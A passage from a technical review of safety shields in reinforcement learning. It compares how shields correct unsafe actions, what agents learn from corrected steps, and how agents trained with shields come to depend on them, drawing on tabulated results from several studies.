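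Both results are useful because equal training budgets show which agent learns faster and training to convergence shows which ends up better. On Circle, CPO still performed worse than the agent with the better shield after convergence. The shielded agent never left the permitted area, so CPO could have followed the same behaviour without exceeding any cost limit. CPO must therefore have converged to a suboptimal policy.

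The paper also proves that a perfect shield, which blocks only actions that would make it impossible to stay safe, does not lower the final return below that of the best policy that never breaks the safety requirement. With enough training, a shielded agent should therefore reach the same return as an ideal unshielded agent held to the same absolute requirement.

The learning algorithm matters too. SAC stores and reuses old experience, while CPO learns from recent experience, so part of CPO's slow progress may be unrelated to its constraints. Unshielded SAC is the better test of what the shield adds, and it also levelled off within the budget. *ProSh* compares its shielded agent with a closely matched constrained opponent, TD3-Lagrangian, which also builds on TD3. It tests four other constrained agents as well, but warns that its opponents are not always directly comparable. In most cases,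 only PPO-Sauté was safe during training.

The equal budgets in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* cover only the time spent learning the task, not the experience already used to train the shields to recognize what was dangerous in the simulator.

### When an ablation removes two things

An ablation removes one part of a system to find out what it contributes. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) used an ablation to test a shield for agents that decide both what to do and how long to wait before the next decision. Longer waits save computation and communication. If the shield predicts that an angle will exceed a safe threshold, it hands control to a backup controller for the shortest possible interval, and the agent loses 100 points.

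Haroon and colleagues switched off the shield and the penalty together in their ablation. The average wait became shorter on all three tasks, and they concluded that the shield was essential. But the penalty alone might have taught the agent to avoid risky waits. Separating the two causes requires four agents: one with only the shield, one with only the penalty, one with both and one with neither.

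Another of their opponents, a Lagrangian agent, comes close to having only the penalty. It uses the same safety prediction as the shield, but responds with an adjustable penalty and never overrides an action. The table gives average waits in seconds over three runs, using the best saved version of the agent from each run.

| Agent | Pendulum | Cartpole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield or intervention penalty | 0.266 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
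| Adjustable penalty only | 0.304 | 0.149 | 0.188 |
| Shield and fixed penalty | 0.385 | 0.308 | 0.281 |

The adjustable penalty helped only on the pendulum, which suggests that the shield itself mattered. The evidence would be stronger with a fourth agent that had the shield but no penalty. Hamilton and colleagues included all four combinations of shield and penalty in their experiment with 880 agents, and the agent trained with a penalty but no shield was consistently among the best when tested without a shield. The shields of He and colleagues and of Banerjee and colleagues also penalise the agent when they intervene, so the effects of shield and penalty are mixed there too.

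The Lagrangian agent is an unusually fair constrained opponent because it has the same safety test as the shield. On the quadrotor, it exceeded the safe angle on 35% of steps. Haroon and colleagues list the shielded agent's violations as zero by construction, but acknowledge that their proof doesn't by itself guarantee that the angle stays below the threshold.

The shield's advantage disappeared in another experiment with a more complex quadrotor and a different learning algorithm, SAC. The Lagrangian agent waited about 0.31 seconds between decisions and the shielded agent 0.30, and neither had any violations. With both the shield and the penalty removed, the wait was still about 0.31 seconds, but the drone's tilt roughly doubled. Because the task and the algorithm both changed, it's unclear which made the shield less important.

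*FAITH* (2026), which presents a learned safety filter, includes a narrower ablation that keeps the filter but stops the agent from learning through it. Return fell because the agent no longer adapted to the filter's corrections, and safety got slightly worse.

### Should the opponent have the shield's knowledge?

One objection to giving both agents equal knowledge is that the purpose of a shield is to use knowledge. An engineer who knows how a drone moves would be foolish to make it learn that by crashing. Unlike a plain agent, a shield can use a model, so removing this advantage from the comparison might seem to remove the reason for shielding.

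The objection is sound when the choice is between building a shield and training an ordinary agent. The engineer should then compare the shielded agent with whatever agent would otherwise be used, and include the effort of obtaining the model. But an engineer who already has a model could also use it to plan, to give the agent practice in simulation, or to calculate penalties. To find out whether blocking actions is the best use of the model, the engineer should compare the shielded agent with unshielded agents that also use the model.

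If the application allows no violations during training, an unshielded agent that learns by trial and error isn't a real alternative. A better opponent is the shield's own backup controller, because comparing against it shows whether learning adds anything. Haroon and colleagues ran their backup controller alone on the three simpler tasks. It was always stable with the shortest wait between decisions, but when the wait was fixed at the learning agent's average, it lost control on all three tasks after an average of about 1 to 2.5 seconds. The learning agent could keep going by varying its waits.

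## Does it matter how the shield corrects an action?

Two shields that block the same actions can still produce very different agents, because they substitute different actions and give the agent different data to learn from. In some experiments, these choices mattered as much as whether the agent had a shield.

### Correcting a single unsafe action

Suppose a drone is flying down a narrow corridor. Its sideways thrust can range from −1 to 1, but at its current position and speed only values from −0.5 to 0.5 are safe. The agent proposes 0.8. Let $a$ be the proposed action and $\tilde a$ the action the drone carries out.

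A shield that uses *replacement* discards an unsafe proposal and substitutes a safe action $\psi(s)$ that need not resemble it:

$$\tilde a=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s),\\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The substitute might come from a backup controller that pushes the drone gently the other way, with a thrust of −0.3, or it might be chosen at random from the safe range.

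A shield that uses *projection* carries out the safe action closest to the proposal, here 0.5:

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{a'\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\|a'-a\| .$$

*Masking* is how a pre-shield works. If the agent has a list of actions, the mask removes the unsafe ones and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\pi(a'\mid s)}\quad\text{for safe } a .$$

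Suppose a robot on tile A2 of the grid with the pit would move right with probability 0.7 and in each other direction with probability 0.1. If the shield masks the move right, the robot chooses each of the other directions with probability one third.

The drone has no list of actions to shorten. Krasowski and colleagues therefore squeeze the full range $[l,u]$ into the safe range $[l_s,u_s]$:

$$\tilde a=l_s+(a-l)\,\frac{u_s-l_s}{u-l}.$$

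This halves every thrust in the corridor, including those that were already safe.

| Correction | Agent outputs 0.8 | Agent outputs 0.6 | Agent outputs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, backup controller | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Replacement, random | Anything from −0.5 to 0.5 | Anything from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Projection | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Masking by rescaling | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The corrections also affect which actions the agent tries. If its outputs follow a bell curve centered on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 69% of them are above 0.5. Projection changes all of these to 0.5, so the drone repeatedly tries the edge of the safe range and rarely the middle. Random replacement spreads them evenly over the safe range, and rescaling preserves the shape of the curve.

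Replacement is often the easiest to build, because the shield needs only one safe action, while masking needs the whole set of safe actions. Projection has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could leave that problem without a solution, so projection also needed a fallback.

### Which action should the agent learn from?

After a post-shield intervenes, there are two actions for the same step, the proposal and the correction. The next state and the reward come from the correction. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record the step for training:

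| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Own action | Proposal | Task reward |
| Own action with penalty | Proposal | Task reward minus a penalty |
| Corrected action | Correction | Task reward |
| Both | Proposal and correction, as two entries | With the penalty for the proposal, without it for the correction |

Storing the agent's own action correctly describes the drone and shield together. If the agent proposes a thrust of 0.8 and the shield changes it to 0.5, the stored data records what happens when the agent proposes 0.8 in that state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a task combined with a fixed shield is still a Markov decision process, so algorithms that converge on such processes still converge. Storing the corrected action is also accurate, but it describes the drone without its shield.

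Which record works depends on the learning algorithm. *On-policy* methods such as PPO learn only from data that the current policy has just produced. They make an action more likely if it did better than average and less likely if it did worse:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat A(s,a)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters and $\hat A$ estimates how much better than average the action was. The formula assumes that the policy chose the recorded actions. If the shield chose some of them, the update is biased.

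Suppose a robot reaches a junction. Turning left is unsafe, so the shield makes the robot go straight on instead, for a return of 1. Turning right gives a return of 2. The agent proposes left 80% of the time and the other directions 10% each, so its average return is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. A simple policy keeps a score for each direction, and a higher score means a higher probability. With a learning rate of 1, the average changes to the scores are:

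| Direction | Own action recorded | Corrected action recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 × (1 − 1.1) = −0.08 | 0 |
| Straight on | 0.1 × (1 − 1.1) = −0.01 | 0.9 × (1 − 1.1) = −0.09 |
| Right | 0.1 × (2 − 1.1) = +0.09 | 0.1 × (2 − 1.1) = +0.09 |

Proposing left causes most of the below-average results. But when the robot records the corrected action, straight on, the score for straight on falls and the score for left stays the same, so the agent will keep proposing left almost as often as before.

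With continuous actions, the update can push the policy toward unsafe actions. Suppose the drone's proposals have an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the recorded action is the projected thrust, 0.5. If the result was worse than average, the update moves the policy away from 0.5 and further into the unsafe range. The size of the update also grows with the distance between the recorded action and the policy's average. The projected thrust is three standard deviations away and the backup controller's thrust of −0.3 is eleven, so replacing the action would distort learning more than projecting it.

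*Off-policy* methods such as TD3, SAC and DQN reuse old data, which may come from earlier policies or from another controller. DQN, for example, learns the value of each action in a state and prefers the action with the highest value. At the junction, DQN can learn from "the robot went straight on and got 1" whether the agent or the shield chose the action. But if the record contains only corrected actions, DQN never learns the value of proposing left, and may keep proposing it because its initial estimate was high. Storing both the proposed and the corrected action avoids this problem. Alshiekh and colleagues suggested doing so for their shields, although they normally stored the corrected action.

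Some published advice does not distinguish between on-policy and off-policy learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the action that the shield chose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the critic, the part of an agent that estimates values, should learn from the executed action and not only from the unsafe proposal. Both recommendations make sense for off-policy learning. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) says that on-policy methods must store the agent's own action, while off-policy methods may store either that action or the executed one.

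A system can also train its parts on different records. In *FAITH*, PPO updates the task policy using the agent's own actions and the rewards that follow the filter's corrections. The safety critic learns off-policy from a replay buffer, which keeps examples of danger that the current policy no longer encounters.

### Testing the three corrections with the same safe set

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on their pendulum and quadrotor tasks, using the same safe set for every shield. They tested five algorithm variants: TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions. They ran each configuration ten times, with 60,000 steps per run on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

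No shielded agent violated the safety requirement, but the unshielded agents violated it while training on the quadrotor. The pendulum task was too easy to reveal much difference between the correction methods, since almost every trained agent earned nearly the same reward. The main exceptions were PPO agents trained on projected actions.

On the quadrotor, random replacement gave the highest average reward during training when agents learned from their own actions. Adding a fixed penalty for each intervention raised the average reward for both replacement and projection above that of the unshielded agents. The table shows the trained agents' average reward over 30 test episodes. Values closer to zero are better.

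| Algorithm | Correction | Own action | Own with penalty | Corrected action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | Replacement | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.43 |
| | Projection | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| PPO, discrete | Replacement | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.42 |
| | Projection | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.44 |
| TD3 | Replacement | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| | Projection | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| SAC | Replacement | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
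| | Projection | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| DQN | Replacement | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| | Projection | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

The last column shows that training on corrected actions made PPO, which is on-policy, worse in all four rows, sometimes by a wide margin, but barely affected the off-policy algorithms. Krasowski and colleagues conclude from the training curves that training on corrected actions helps projection and harms replacement. In the final tests, however, it helped projection only slightly, and only with the off-policy algorithms.

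Replacement did better than projection in most rows, but not when continuous PPO learned from its own actions. The choice of substitute action also mattered. With discrete PPO and no penalty, the reward was −0.13 with random safe actions and −0.34 with the backup controller. With the penalty, the rewards were closer, at −0.11 and −0.19.

One reason for projection's weaker results may be that it leaves the system near the edge of the safe set, where fewer safe actions are available at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues found that the range of safe actions could become very small after several unsafe proposals in a row.

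Masking had a different handicap. The rescaling method requires the safe actions to form a box with the same centre as the full range. If thrusts from −0.5 to 0.9 were safe, for example, the mask could offer only −0.5 to 0.5. The safe set of states was therefore the same for every shield, but the masked agents could have fewer actions to choose from. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, designed three masks that allow safe sets of other shapes. One of them, the ray mask, shrinks each action towards the centre $c$ of the safe set:

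$$\tilde a=c+\frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{full}}(a)}\,(a-c),$$

where $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{full}}$ are the distances from $c$ to the edges of the safe set and the full range, in the direction of $a$. With a safe range of −0.5 to 0.9, a proposal of 0.8 becomes 0.725. PPO with any of the three masks learned faster and reached a higher reward than PPO without a mask on four control tasks, so the weak results for masking on the quadrotor may come partly from the box.

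### Intervention rates that measure different things

Krasowski and colleagues also report that replacement relied on its safety mechanism much less than projection or masking did. The comparison with projection is sound because both rates are the share of steps on which the shield changed the action. With SAC on the quadrotor, for example, replacement changed the action on 5% of steps and projection on 52%.

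The rate for masking is defined as the average size of the safe action set over an episode, divided by its size when the system is perfectly balanced. An agent that keeps a pendulum upright should therefore score close to 1. The published rates for such agents are 0.00, so the figures are probably one minus this ratio.

Either way, the rate measures how much the mask restricted the agent, not how often the agent would have chosen something unsafe. Suppose the safe range is full size for half an episode and half that size for the rest. The masking rate would be 25% even if the agent would only ever choose small, safe thrusts. A replacement shield would have a rate of zero for the same agent. The masking rate therefore can't be ranked against the other two.

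### How far the result for replacement extends

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites this benchmark as showing that replacement is the best-performing correction. But Krasowski and colleagues limit the result to their two stabilisation tasks and call for tests on more complex ones.

The ranking could well depend on the type of task. The best action is often well inside the safe range in stabilisation, but at its edge when steering around an obstacle. Suppose the drone's agent proposes a thrust of 0.8 and projection reduces it to 0.5. If the best thrust is 0, the projected thrust is off by 0.5, while a random safe thrust is off by only 0.25 on average. If the best safe thrust is 0.5, projection gives exactly that, while a random safe thrust is off by 0.5 on average.

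A better substitute action might also outperform both. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* notes that a backup controller or a random choice selects a safe action without regard to which one best serves the goal. The planning shield of Banerjee and colleagues does consider the goal, which helps explain why it outperforms the simple shield.

### When different proposals have the same result

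Projection turns thrusts of 0.6 and 0.8 both into 0.5, so the agent can't tell from the results that 0.6 was closer to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, and studied how it affects learning when the projection is part of the environment and when it is part of the policy.

In the environment version, the agent treats the shield as part of the world. Its critic learns the value of each proposed action, and the policy moves towards proposals with higher values. But every proposed thrust above 0.5 has the same value, so a perfect critic is flat there and gives the policy no direction for improvement.

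In the policy version, the projection is the last layer of the agent's neural network, and the critic judges only safe actions. Training has to work backwards through the projection. If $\Phi$ is the projection and $Q$ the critic's estimate, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}=\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial\tilde a}.$$

Above 0.5, a small change in the proposal doesn't change the executed action, so $\partial\Phi/\partial a=0$. The critic may assign a higher value to a lower thrust, but the policy receives no gradient toward it.

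With several controls, projection removes only part of the learning signal. If the first control is limited to 0.5 and the second is unrestricted, projection turns both (0.8, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.3) into (0.5, 0.3). The agent can still improve the second control, but not the first. At a corner of the safe set, where two limits apply at once, it may get no signal for either.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both versions. They expected aliasing to do more harm in the policy version, because there the projection itself makes the gradient zero, and errors in the critic can't change that. A real critic always has some error, and in the other version this can leave a slope where the true values are flat.

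Replacement causes aliasing too. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that when a shield switches to a fixed fallback, the executed action no longer depends on the policy. But replacement often causes a jump in value at the edge of the safe range, which an agent can discover by trying actions on both sides. Projection causes no jump, because 0.51 and 0.5 have the same result.

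### Restoring the signal

The usual repair in the environment version is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

$$r'=r-w\,\|a-\tilde a\|^2 .$$

With $w=1$, the penalty is 0.09 for a proposal of 0.8 and 0.01 for a proposal of 0.6, so the agent again receives different rewards for them. A fixed penalty would be the same for both. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried several penalties on a quadrotor and got the best results with this squared penalty. They argue that, in theory, the penalty need not reduce the final return, because the agent can avoid it by proposing the corrected action. In practice, the result depends on the weight $w$.

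In the policy version, a penalty in the reward doesn't help because the signal still has to pass through the projection. Markgraf and colleagues tested two alternatives. A *distance loss* adds the squared correction directly to the training objective, which pulls proposed actions to the edge of the safe set but no further. A *penalty critic*, which they introduced, is a second network that predicts the total future penalty. It can pull proposed actions inside the safe set because it also accounts for actions that lead to corrections later.

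They tested these versions on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a task where the agent steers around obstacles to a goal, and a building where the agent controls a battery and a heat pump. They trained each configuration seven times. The table gives the average return with TD3, using the best of four penalty weights for each repair.

| Task | Environment | Environment with penalty | Policy | Policy with distance loss | Policy with penalty critic |
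|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without repairs, the policy version did much worse on every task except the pendulum, as the theory predicts. Both repairs improved it on all four tasks, and the better of them matched or beat the environment version with a penalty. The distance loss did best among obstacles, where the best action is often at the edge of the safe set. The penalty critic did best on the other tasks.

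These improvements are probably somewhat overstated, because each repair had four chances to get a good result, one for each weight, while the unrepaired versions had only one. The appendix also gives identical figures for the distance loss on the building task under TD3 and another algorithm, A2C, so one set is probably a copying error. The policy version took roughly 3 to 12 times as much computing time as the environment version.

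The penalty was less reliable here than in the experiments of Krasowski and colleagues. In the environment version, it lowered TD3's return on the pendulum and building tasks at every penalty weight. The pendulum agent had hardly needed the shield even without the penalty. On the building task, the return fell even though the penalty cut interventions from 17 per episode to 3 or fewer. A low intervention rate may therefore mean that the agent has become too cautious.

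A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned the same way whether the projection was part of the environment or part of the policy. This is because its critic estimates the value of states only, and its policy update uses the action the agent originally chose and the reward that followed, which are the same in both cases. On the pendulum task, adding a penalty raised A2C's return from −177 to −25, and adding a distance loss raised it to −7. On the obstacle task, every fix lowered the average return. With the largest penalty, the return fell from −19 to −56, and interventions rose from 57 to 100 per episode.

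### "Shielded" is not a complete description

In the quadrotor experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, the comparison with an unshielded agent depended heavily on how the shield corrected actions and what the agent learned from. Unshielded PPO with discrete actions finished with a reward of −0.11 and no violations in its test episodes. Shielded PPO finished with the same reward when the shield used random replacement and a penalty, but with −0.44 when it used projection and the agent learned from the corrected actions. Researchers using the same safe set and learning algorithm could therefore conclude from this task either that shielding has no effect on reward or that it lowers it severely.

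With TD3, how the shield corrected an action hardly affected the outcome. All the shielded versions finished between −0.16 and −0.26, while the unshielded agent finished at −0.90 and was almost constantly in violation.

"Shielded" can therefore refer to several kinds of agent, so readers of a comparison need to know how the shield corrects actions, including how it chooses any substitute, and which action and reward the agent learns from. If the shield uses projection, they also need to know whether the projection is part of the environment or the policy. If there is a penalty, they need its formula and weight.

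## Should the shield stay on during testing?

Studies of shielding usually test each agent the way it was trained, with or without a shield. Tappler and colleagues, for example, paused training every 1,000 episodes and ran each agent for 1,000 test episodes without random exploration, leaving the shielded agents' shields in place. This compares two complete systems, but it doesn't show whether a lower violation count comes from training with a shield, having one during the test, or both. Researchers can separate the two effects by training agents with and without a shield and testing each agent both ways.

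| Trained | Tested | Practical question |
|---|---|---|
| Without a shield | Without | How safe is ordinary learning? |
| Without a shield | With | Can an engineer add a shield to an existing agent? |
| With a shield | With | How does the complete shielded system perform? |
| With a shield | Without | Did the agent itself learn to be safe? |

*ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) ran all four tests on a simulated car that has to drive along a curved road without hitting stationary pedestrians. The shield corrects the steering when the car would get too close to a pedestrian. The table shows the share of 200 test drives in which the car hit a pedestrian.

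| | Tested without the shield | Tested with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the shield | 8.5% | 0% |
| Trained with the shield | 44% | 0% |

Ferlez and colleagues found that the shield prevented every collision for both agents during testing. Without it, the agent trained without a shield had a collision rate of 8.5%, and the agent trained with one was about five times as likely to hit someone. The usual comparison tests each agent under the conditions it was trained in, so it compares 8.5% with 0% and makes shielded training look safer. The study trained only one agent of each kind, so luck may account for some of the difference between them when tested without the shield.

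### How an agent comes to depend on its shield

Action aliasing, where different proposals have the same result, can make an agent depend on its shield. On the start tile of the grid with the pit, a post-shield might change "right", which leads into the pit, to "up". An agent that learns from its own proposals then has no reason to prefer either. Without the shield, an agent that chooses between them at random would try to move right half the time. That move works as intended nine times in ten, so the robot would fall into the pit on its first move in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of episodes. Even a small penalty for each intervention would give the agent a reason to prefer "up".

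Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if it needs the shield to be safe and successful after training. They test for this by comparing the same trained agent's results with the shield on and off.

### The experiment with 880 agents

Hamilton and colleagues trained agents on the pendulum and on spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions. In the docking tasks they used four shields. A *switching* shield replaces the agent's action with a backup controller's, and a *minimal-change* shield uses projection. Each type came in two versions, one that decides when to intervene using a safe set defined in advance and one that simulates the backup controller to check whether the spacecraft could stay safe.

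They compared five training set-ups:

1. a plain agent;
2. a penalised agent;
3. a shielded agent with no penalty;
4. a shielded agent with a penalty for interventions;
5. a shielded agent that learns from the corrected action.

The results cover 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, shield, set-up and algorithm. Two docking tasks, four shields, five set-ups and two algorithms (PPO and SAC) make 80 combinations. The pendulum adds eight, because it has one shield and its results leave out the penalised agent, one of the five set-ups. After training, each agent completed 100 test episodes with the shield on and 100 with it off.

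On the pendulum, PPO agents that learned from their own actions kept it upright in every test episode, with or without the shield. Those that learned from corrected actions also lasted all 200 steps with the shield, but only 65 on average without it.

Results varied more on the docking tasks. The table shows the share of test episodes in which PPO agents docked successfully in two dimensions, first with the shield on and then with it off.

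| Shield | Plain | Penalised | Shielded, no penalty | Shielded, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, safe set given | 0.60 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Switching, simulated | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.34 | 0.73 / 0.46 |
| Minimal change, safe set given | 0.61 / 0.37 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.23 | 0.93 / 0.80 |
| Minimal change, simulated | 0.49 / 0.20 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.96 / 0.19 | 0.95 / 0.77 |

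The fourth column shows the clearest dependence on the shield. With the simulated switching shield, for example, agents trained without a penalty docked in 92% of episodes with the shield on and 34% with it off. With the shield on, they took an average of 483 steps, and the shield intervened on 137 of them. With it off, they averaged 176 steps and broke the speed limit on 148.

A stable success rate doesn't rule out dangerous behaviour. In the first row, agents trained with a shield and no penalty docked almost as often when tested without the shield, but they broke the speed limit on two thirds of their steps. A test for dependence on the shield should therefore count violations as well as successes.

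The results in three dimensions were quite different. With the simulated switching shield and a penalty, agents docked in 89% of episodes with the shield on and 92% with it off. Without a penalty, they docked in only 50% with the shield on and 44% with it off, so they were unreliable either way.

Learning from corrected actions worked badly with PPO, as it did for Krasowski and colleagues. No group of PPO agents trained this way docked in more than 3% of episodes in either docking task.

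Adding a shield to an agent after training could also sharply reduce its success rate. In three dimensions, penalised agents docked in 80% of episodes without a shield and in 3% with the simulated minimal-change shield, which intervened on every step. Three groups of agents trained in different ways had the same average return and episode length under this shield, so the shield was evidently determining every action.

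Hamilton and colleagues found dependence on the shield more often with PPO than with SAC. But in the two-dimensional task, no group of SAC agents docked in more than 6% of episodes, even with a shield, so removing it could not lower their success rate by much.

### Why dependence varied

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the shield, and that the random seed determines which ones do. This is plausible because, with a shield and no penalty, an agent can dock by slowing down itself or by approaching fast and letting the shield brake. Both can earn the reward, so which habit the agent learns could depend on what it happens to discover early on.

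Their evidence for variation between runs is weaker than it looks. They point to the larger standard deviations in the groups that became dependent, but for a yes-or-no result the standard deviation follows directly from the mean. At a success rate of 0.34 it is √(0.34 × 0.66), or about 0.47, which is the published figure. It would be the same whether three or four of the ten agents always docked and the rest never did, or all ten docked about a third of the time. Separate results for each run would show how much the runs varied.

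The size of the penalty probably mattered too. Each intervention deducted 0.001 points, so the penalised agents in the second row of the table, with 108 interventions per episode, lost about 0.1 points per episode, while docking earned 1 point. Each step above the speed limit deducted at least 0.1 points, a hundred times the penalty for one intervention.

This may explain the contrast between two and three dimensions. In three dimensions, agents trained without a penalty had an average return of −33 with the shield on. They could hardly have scored so low without often speeding, so the shield seems to have allowed some speeds that the task penalised. Agents trained with penalties would have received the larger penalty for these speeds and learned to slow down. In two dimensions, the average return was about 2, so the shield must have prevented nearly all speeding, leaving only the tiny penalty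 for relying on it. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size to future work.

The penalised unshielded agent was the most consistent across the whole experiment. It trained without a shield to brake for it, so it experienced the consequences of speeding. The penalty also gave it feedback at every unsafe step, well before it docked or crashed. In the two-dimensional results, switching a shield on or off changed its success rate by no more than 3 percentage points.

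It isn't the best choice for every purpose, though. Hamilton and colleagues ranked the set-ups mainly by their results without a shield. When tested with the shield on, agents trained with both a shield and a penalty docked more often than agents trained with only the penalty in three of the table's four rows.

Chance also makes these rankings less reliable. The penalised agents' results without a shield should be about the same in every row, because neither their training nor that test involved a shield, but they range from 0.68 to 0.93. The falls within the fourth column are more reliable, since each compares the same ten agents with and without the shield.

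### Learning to play Snake with a shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) studies dependence on the shield in a two-player version of the video game Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by making the other snake crash into it. Whenever the agent's snake enters a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of a collision for each choice at the next crossing and blocks the choices that are too risky.

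The agents trained with deep Q-learning for 270,000 steps in four ways: without a shield, with an ordinary shield, and with two *informed* shields. An informed shield also gives each blocked action a reward of −100, so the agent learns that the action is bad even though it doesn't carry it out. Two of the three shields were strict and blocked any action with a collision risk above 1%. The third was lenient and blocked only actions with a risk above 50%.

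All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. Könighofer and colleagues then tested agents whose rewards encouraged them to cut off their opponent, which involves getting dangerously close. The table gives the number of wins in 1,000 games.

| Training | Shield off | Shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield, 1% | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% | 776 | 919 |
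| Informed shield, 50% | 741 | 925 |

With the shield off, the agent trained without one won the most games, 94 more than the next best agent, and had fewer collisions. With the shield on, the agents performed about equally well. At a win rate of about 91%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 9 wins in 1,000 games, so most of the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. The 94-win gap is too large to come from chance in the test games, although chance in training could have contributed.

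With the ordinary shield, the agent never crashes, so it gets no negative reward for dangerous moves, and they can look as good as safe ones. The informed shields were supposed to fix this but helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty came too early, which made it harder for the agent to learn the connection between the penalised choice and the danger. The unshielded agent loses points for the move that causes a crash, whereas an informed shield penalises a choice that might lead to a crash several moves later.

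The shielded agents also had less practice in escaping dangerous positions, since a snake that never enters a risky corridor has little chance to learn what to do inside one. Because deep Q-learning is off-policy, the result shows that dependence on the shield isn't confined to on-policy algorithms such as PPO.

Penalties worked much better in a simpler task. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained agents to cross a flat area with randomly placed obstacles. Their shield makes the smallest change to the agent's velocity that keeps the agent from approaching an obstacle too fast. Their penalty grows as the proposed velocity gets further from a safe one. They tested the agents in 1,000 random layouts.

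| Training | Success with shield | Success without shield |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shield nor penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Shield only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Shield and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Once the shield was removed, the agent trained with a shield but no penalty again did worse than the agent trained without a shield. Adding the penalty removed most of the dependence on the shield. But the penalty alone did nearly as well, and the difference of 0.8 percentage points could be due to chance. With random disturbances added to the motion, the combination had a clearer lead, 91.7% to 87.6%. The penalty may have worked better here than in Snake because a velocity that points at a nearby obstacle is dangerous almost immediately.

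### Switching the shield off during training

Another way to reduce dependence is to remove the shield while the agent can still learn. Carr and colleagues tried this on their six grid tasks with limited information. Agents trained for 5,000 episodes and had a full shield for the first 1,000. Carr and colleagues then either removed the shield suddenly or phased it out gradually, applying it with a probability $p$ that fell from 1 towards 0. As $p$ fell, the agent's unsafe choices took effect more often, and it began to receive the negative rewards that the shield had prevented.

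| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

These figures are averages over the six tasks, and an episode can contain at most one violation. After the sudden switch-off, nearly half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes contained a violation. When the shield was phased out gradually, almost none did, and the agent's reward stayed close to that of an agent that kept its shield. By the time the agent had to act without the shield, it had learned how to reach the goal safely and had less need to explore.

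The count of 27 violations during learning partly reflects how slowly the shield faded, since a shield that acts in most episodes prevents most violations. The low count after learning, five violations, is better evidence that the agent had learned to act safely. But the agent still broke the rule, so this method is unsuitable where it must never do so.

Even those of Carr's agents whose shield was removed abruptly finished with about half as many violations as agents that had never had one. In the Snake and driving experiments, by contrast, agents trained with a shield were less safe once it was removed than agents trained without one. The results probably differ because Carr's agents trained for another 4,000 episodes, which gave them time to correct bad habits. Removing a shield from a finished agent tests what it has already learned, whereas removing it during training also tests how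 quickly the agent can adapt.

### Does a permanent shield have to be unlearned?

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reply that dependence on the shield "is not a problem" if the shield stays on when the agent is deployed. A permanent shield is part of the system, as brakes are part of a car, so the agent should learn to work with it and be tested with it on.

Their experiment with a simulated drone supports this view. The drone had to follow a figure-eight path that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so following it exactly would break the safety requirement. The table gives the average return, which measures how closely the drone followed the path and can't exceed 250.

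| Training | Return with shield | Return without shield |
|---|---|---|
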